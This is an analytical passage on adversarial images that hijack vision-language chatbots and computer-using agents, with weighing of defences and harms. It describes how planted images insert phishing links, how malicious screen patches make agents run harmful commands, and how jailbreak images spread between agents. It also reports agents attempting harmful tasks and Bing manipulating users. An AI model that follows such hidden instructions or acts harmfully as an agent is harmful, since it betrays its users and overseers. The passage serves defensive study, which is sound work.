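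According to Zhang and colleagues, research on adversarial training had rarely been applied to deployed language models, perhaps because the training makes them less accurate. A company that uses it gives every customer a somewhat worse model to protect against an attack that few of them will encounter.

### Checking the input and the answer

A system can look for suspicious images instead of repairing every one. Zhang and colleagues compared the encoder's vectors for an image with its vectors for slightly changed copies, such as a flipped or blurred version. The vectors should stay similar for an ordinary photograph, but they may shift for an attack image because small changes can disrupt its computed pattern.

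Zhang and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. On MiniGPT-4, it averaged 0.86 for ordinary images and 0.61 for altered ones. On LLaVA, the averages were 0.45 and 0.40, too close to separate the two kinds reliably. They didn't choose a threshold for raising an alarm, so the test has no measured false-alarm rate. They also didn't test an attacker who tried to keep the vectors similar.

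This check ignores the user's question, so it may miss a harmful request split between typed text and an image. Catching such requests requires a classifier that reads the image and text together, but its image encoder gives an attacker another network to fool.

Good evidence on these classifiers would include how many computed images they catch and how many ordinary images they flag. Zhang and colleagues mention two existing filters, Llama Guard and a commercial service from Lakera, but didn't test either. They note that both deal with other kinds of attack. Qi and colleagues also discuss filters without testing them as a defence, and warn that false alarms from moderation tools can introduce bias and make a chatbot less useful.

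The chatbot's answer is easier to check than the request, because it is usually in plain language even when the request is a row of symbols. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* tested a small text classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, on answers to its visual ciphers. The classifier flagged most of the answers that complied and rarely flagged a refusal.

Refusals are easy to recognise as safe, though. A harder test would measure how often the classifier flags frank but harmless answers, such as descriptions of a medicine's side effects or a crime novel's plot. The test also wasn't adaptive, because the researchers had designed their ciphers to get past the chatbot, not the classifier. An attacker who knew about the classifier could look for harmful answers that it misses.

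### How false alarms add up

Even a small false-alarm rate can make a detector hard to use when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot receives 10 million images a day, 100 of them adversarial. A detector catches 95% of the adversarial images and wrongly flags 0.5% of the ordinary ones.

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 9,999,900 | about 50,000 |

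The probability that a flagged image is really adversarial is:

$$
P(\text{adversarial} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{95}{95 + 50{,}000} \approx 0.19\%
$$

If the chatbot refuses every flagged image, it rejects 50,000 ordinary pictures a day to stop 95 attacks, so only about one alarm in 530 is correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 1,000 false alarms a day, and still only one alarm in twelve would be correct.

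A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, both would flag about 90 of the attacks and only 250 ordinary images, so about a quarter of the images flagged by both would be attacks. Real detectors are unlikely to be that independent, because a grainy old photograph may trigger both.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the system does next. Refusing a picture annoys the user, while running DiffPure on it only uses some computation and perhaps removes a little detail. The company could therefore use a sensitive detector to decide which pictures to clean, and refuse a picture only when the evidence is stronger. The balance also depends on the setting, because a service that mostly receives pictures from strangers may see many more attacks than one where people upload their own holiday photos.

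### Which defence suits which effect?

An output filter works only when something in the answer looks wrong. Cleaning the picture and using a more robust encoder don't depend on that, because both act before the model writes anything.

| Effect of the image | What an output filter could detect | Evidence for defences that act on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs and other abuse | Offensive words | DiffPure and robust encoders reduced it. |
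| Answer to a forbidden request | Dangerous content, even in polite language | A robust encoder reduced it, less so with large pixel changes. |
| Attacker's sentence or link | A known link or repeated wording | A robust encoder blocked exact sentences with small pixel changes. |
| Pirate voice | Almost nothing, since users may ask for it | Cleaning could help, but the tests covered tone, not voices. |
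| Positive or negative slant | Almost nothing in a single answer | JPEG and DiffPure restored the usual tone; a visible patch defeated JPEG. |

Political slants are especially hard for output filters to handle. A filter that blocked every answer favouring one party would also block a fair summary of that party's speech when a user asked for one. The company doesn't have the unaltered picture, but it could ask the model the same question about a cleaned copy and compare the two answers. This would roughly double the work, and some differences would arise by chance. It would be simpler to give the user the answer about the cleaned copy.

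This cleaning does little against an image with readable words or a recognisable harmful scene, because good cleaning preserves both and a good encoder represents them accurately. To defend against a typed instruction in a picture, the company has to extract and check the words, or train the model to treat them as content rather than orders. If the model is an agent, limits on what it may do can contain the damage when these defences fail.

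## How much harm can follow if the chatbot can only write?

A chatbot that can only write can't delete a file or send money, whatever picture someone shows it. For this reason, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches* that attacks on agents are much more serious. They write that much of the harmful text that attacks produce isn't directly actionable and may be no more dangerous than what people can find with a search engine. They suggest that the main damage so far may have been to the reputations of the companies that released the models.

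The argument is that the attack produces only text, which does nothing until a person reads it and acts on it, and that a user who forces abuse out of a chatbot is usually the only person who sees it, so they mostly harm no one else.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, reached a similar view after testing typed jailbreaks, one of which made ChatGPT swear at the user in reply to a harmless question. They still thought normal users were "unlikely to be harmed", because such prompts are hard to develop and OpenAI can usually recognise and block them. But that reasoning applies to jailbreaks that users have to paste in themselves, and with a planted image an ordinary user can supply the attack without knowing it.

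Aichberger and colleagues argue that malicious text from a chatbot that can only write is not inherently worse than spam or phishing emails. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because phishing emails are also only text, and they do harm whenever someone believes them. The seriousness of the threat therefore depends on how much the image adds to the harm that people can already do. That differs a lot between someone who wants abusive text, someone who wants dangerous knowledge and someone who has received a planted picture.

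### Someone who wants toxic text

Anyone can write an insult without help, and in 2023 ChatGPT would already write some on request. Zhang, Shen and colleagues first looked at GPT-4's answers to 52,002 ordinary prompts, and only 13 scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective's scale. Then they asked GPT-4 directly for insults in 20 literary styles. It answered every time, and the scores averaged 0.478 and went as high as 0.892.

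GPT-4 did refuse when the researchers asked for insults about an identifiable group, such as a nationality. An image that overcame this refusal would give the user text that GPT-4 otherwise won't write. But the researchers point out that a person could easily adapt the general insults to target a group, so the image would save only a little editing.

Volume is a better reason for concern. Zhang, Shen and colleagues warn that malicious users could greatly increase the amount and intensity of toxic language online. In an experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, skilled human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems started in less than a second and wrote 294 words on average.

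Someone who sends a thousand abusive messages harms other people, so the third step of the argument fails here. But a chatbot without tools can't post anything, so the user has to find the victims, open accounts and get the messages past each website's moderators. For abuse on that scale, an open model with its refusals trained away would also be more practical than a company's chatbot, where the company can close the account, so the altered panda picture adds little for this user.

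### Someone who wants dangerous knowledge

An image can get a model to answer a forbidden question, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. To cause harm with the answer, the user also has to be able to carry out the instructions.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone over eight weeks on tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and a randomly chosen half also had access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

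The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial is a rough guide to what a novice could do after getting past such filters. The models' own safety tuning may still have caused some refusals, though.

| Task completed | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Cell culture alone | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The top row is weak evidence either way because so few people completed the core tasks. With two more successes, the group with language models would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues therefore combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed without a language model,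 this estimate implies that 28% would succeed with one, with an interval from 15% to 52%.

People with language models also got further through the intermediate steps. But the models often gave wrong technical details for one of the harder tasks, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models helped modestly but did not substantially increase the number of novices who finished the work.

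This supports the view that dangerous text is often less useful than it looks, but that view doesn't apply to every forbidden request. A user who wants a fraudulent letter or malicious code needs no laboratory skills, and the chatbot's answer may be most of the finished product.

The trial also used models from the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues call for more such tests as models improve and people get better at using them. An image that jailbreaks a more knowledgeable model is more dangerous than one that jailbreaks MiniGPT-4, even if the two attacks work equally often. The image matters less if a typed jailbreak would get the same answer from the same model.

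### Someone who receives a planted image

The argument that the threat is limited is weakest when someone other than the attacker reads the answer. Some of the images that Zhang and colleagues computed made LLaVA advertise an investment, and others made it include the attacker's link in 25% of its answers. If the link leads to a page that steals passwords, the attacker can use a chatbot with no tools for phishing.

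To estimate how many people might click, suppose that *N* people see the picture and a share *a* of them ask a chatbot about it. Of those people, a share *m* use a chatbot on which the image works. The link appears in a share *r* of the answers, and a share *k* of the people who see it click. The expected number of clicks is:

$$
C = N \times a \times m \times r \times k
$$

Only *r* = 25% comes from an experiment. The other figures are invented: a million people see the picture, 1% of them ask a chatbot one question about it, and 4% of those shown the link click it.

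| Share of users whose chatbot is vulnerable | People asking a vulnerable chatbot | Answers with the link | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 2,500 | 100 |
| One in ten | 1,000 | 250 | 10 |
| One in a thousand | 10 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row assumes that the image works as well on every chatbot as an image computed with LLaVA's weights worked on LLaVA. If the image doesn't transfer to other models, it affects only people whose chatbot runs on the model the attacker used, and the expected number of clicks falls to almost zero. Neither the test of tone on GPT-4o nor the later jailbreaks of commercial chatbots measured *m* for a link.

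Some people would ask more than one question about the picture, which would help the attacker. If each answer had an independent 25% chance of including the link, someone who asked three questions would have a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of seeing it at least once.

Even in the top row, only one viewer in 10,000 clicks. An attacker would do better by writing the link openly under the picture if more than one viewer in 10,000 clicked on it there. Hiding the link has some advantages, since a website can't find it by reading the post and people may trust a link more when their chatbot gives it. But if one viewer in 1,000 would click on the open link, the hidden one would match that only if 40% of the people whose chatbot showed it to them clicked. For phishing aimed at large numbers of people, Aichberger and colleagues' comparison with ordinary spam seems about right.

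An attack on one chosen person doesn't need to reach a million people. Zhang and colleagues, for example, altered a diagram of their own research method so that LLaVA gave a favourable or an unfavourable view of it, depending on the hidden instruction. They had the idea after seeing conference reviews written by language models. An author could put such a diagram in a paper and hope that a reviewer would ask a chatbot about it. The reviewer wouldn't need to click on anything, and the harm would be an unfair decision about which papers to accept.

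The author would still need to know, or guess, which model the reviewer used. If that model was open, the computation would not be much of an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues computed one image in 1 to 3.5 hours on one or two graphics processors.

#### How persuasive is a slanted answer?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much a chatbot's words can change people's opinions. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The discussions typically took 14 minutes. For comparison, other participants had a neutral chat about a non-political topic.

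Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved agreement 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further, about 13 in total. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

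These results are evidence that slanted text can do harm, but they don't measure what an altered picture can do. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade and gave them a strategy that earlier work had found effective. A picture has to produce the slant by itself, and the politically slanted images did so in fewer than half of the answers. Someone who asks what a photograph shows is also unlikely to discuss it for 14 minutes.

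Length matters because much of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they could provide. When the researchers limited an AI to short messages at human speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. But those debaters still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, so short answers can be persuasive too. An experiment could test this more directly by having people ask a chatbot about either an altered or an ordinary picture and then measuring their opinions.

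### What a pirate voice proves

A pirate voice is still not harmful in itself, but a common argument is that it matters because it proves a stranger can control the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this, because the method that gave a chatbot a character's voice could also make it add links. A developer whose chatbot starts talking like a pirate because of a picture should assume that someone will try the same method with a worse goal.

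LLaVA was much harder to push into criticism or a false belief than into adding a link or repeating a sentence, so an image that can make a chatbot talk like a pirate may not be able to achieve a more harmful goal. The developer should measure how often the image can produce each harmful effect, rather than infer it from the pirate voice.

A chatbot's reply can do much more harm if the model also controls tools, because an unwanted command may change the user's files, while an unwanted greeting only annoys the user.

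### When the text becomes an action

An agent's actions also start as text. Aichberger and colleagues studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agent takes a screenshot, and a program called a screen parser marks the buttons, icons and text on it. A VLM reads the marked screenshot and writes what to do next, and other software turns that text into mouse clicks, keystrokes or commands.

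An attacker who controls what the VLM writes can therefore control the computer. The attacker's aim is much the same as in the attack that made LLaVA repeat a fixed sentence, but here the sentence is a command.

Aichberger and colleagues hid the attack in a malicious image patch, a part of the screen whose pixels they had altered. The patch was either in the desktop background or in a picture posted on social media. The victim doesn't have to upload anything, because the agent captures the patch whenever it takes a screenshot.

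The researchers chose two harmful actions: using up the computer's memory and opening a pornographic website. They computed each patch with 12 ordinary tasks and tested it with 12 others on new screens. An attack counted as successful only if the VLM wrote the exact commands. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with no randomness in the model's choice of words and with the most randomness they tested. The last column shows how often they succeeded without randomness when the researchers replaced the screen parser.

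| Patch and action | No randomness | Highest randomness | Different screen parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, memory | 100% | 89% | 59% |
| Desktop, website | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Social media, memory | 100% | 75% | 62% |
| Social media, website | 100% | 84% | 98% |

The patches kept working on new tasks and screens but, like other computed images, transferred poorly to models they weren't computed on. One patch, computed on three models from the Llama 3.2 family, succeeded at least nine times out of ten on each but failed on a fourth model from that family. The tests also assumed that nothing covered the patch on the desktop and that the altered post was at the top of the feed.

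A successful attack can do more harm through an agent than through a chatbot. Aichberger and colleagues point out that if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. At the same rate, an attack on chatbots would show hundreds of people a bad answer, which many of them would ignore. The conference version of their paper, *MIP against Agent*, also gives the example of a patch that makes an agent leak private data.

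One suggested defence is a separate checker that would see only the user's request and the agent's next action, and block actions that didn't fit the request. It wouldn't need to recognise the patch, and the patch couldn't influence it directly, because the checker would never see the screen.

#### Refusals that disappear outside a chat

Agents may also be more willing to do harm when a user simply asks them to. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) gave several models 100 harmful tasks, first in a chat and then as agents with a web browser. About half the tasks involved writing harmful content and spreading it online. The rest involved harmful sequences of actions, such as repeatedly trying to log in to someone else's account.

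GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent, without any jailbreak. Describing tools in a chat didn't cause this increase. The researchers suspect that developers had not included enough agent tasks in safety tuning. The gap was smallest for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, which attempted 11% and 10% of the tasks as agents. With jailbreaks added, at least one approach worked on all 100 tasks for GPT-4o and on 41 for Claude 3 Opus.

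They used no altered pictures, and the harmful requests came from the user. They also counted attempts whether or not the agent did any damage, and all the models date from 2024. The rise from 12% to 74% shows that how often a model refuses in a chat can be a poor predictor of how often it refuses as an agent, but it doesn't measure how easily a planted image could hijack an agent. The consequences also differ, because the user has to send a fraudulent email that a chatbot drafts, while a browser agent can write and send one without anyone reading it first.

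#### Images that spread between agents

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated an image spreading from agent to agent. Each agent ran on a VLM and kept a small album of pictures. In every round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it. The other answered and saved the picture.

The researchers computed an image that agents would tend to choose from their albums and that made them write harmful text. If *c*ₜ is the share of agents that have the image in round *t*, the expected share in the next round is:

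$$
c_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,c_t + \frac{\beta\, c_t\,(1-c_t)}{2}
$$

β is the probability that an agent with the image passes it on when asking a question, and γ is the probability that an agent loses the image during a round. The second term is divided by 2 because only half the agents ask questions each round. If every questioner passes the image on and no agent loses it, the number of agents with the image grows by about half per round at first.

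In tests where one of 256 agents was given the image, about 98% of the agents were writing the harmful text by the 24th round. In the most famous test, nearly all of a million agents wrote it within 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues attribute this to an image given to one agent, but they also write that they started with 1,024 agents to save computation. The formula fits the larger number better. If the image started with one agent and the number of agents with it grew by half each round, it would reach fewer than 300,000 on average after 31 rounds.

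The formula also shows that the image dies out if β is no more than 2γ. If agents pass it on 80% of the time, for example, each one must have at least a 40% chance of losing it per round. Gu and colleagues leave open how to build a practical defence that achieves this.

The simulation made spreading easy, because every agent had to share pictures constantly and the researchers had computed the image on the same kind of model the agents used. It has limited relevance to ordinary chatbots, because a chatbot that answers one person cannot pass a picture on, so the user would have to forward it. But when software passes pictures between models automatically, even text that does nothing by itself can affect many systems beyond the one the attacker reached.

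### Misuse outside the laboratory

Qi, Bagdasaryan, Zhang and their colleagues made their images for experiments, so their results don't show how often anyone has used such images against real users. The real incidents that other researchers mention mostly involve text. Zhang, Shen and colleagues note that Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted users and tried to manipulate them in 2023. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that people use generative AI to rewrite genuine news stories with a political slant, which requires only typed instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

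According to Aichberger and colleagues, within days of Anthropic's 2024 release of an agent that could use a computer, people had made it run harmful commands and download suspicious files. They add that most early work on attacking such agents used text.
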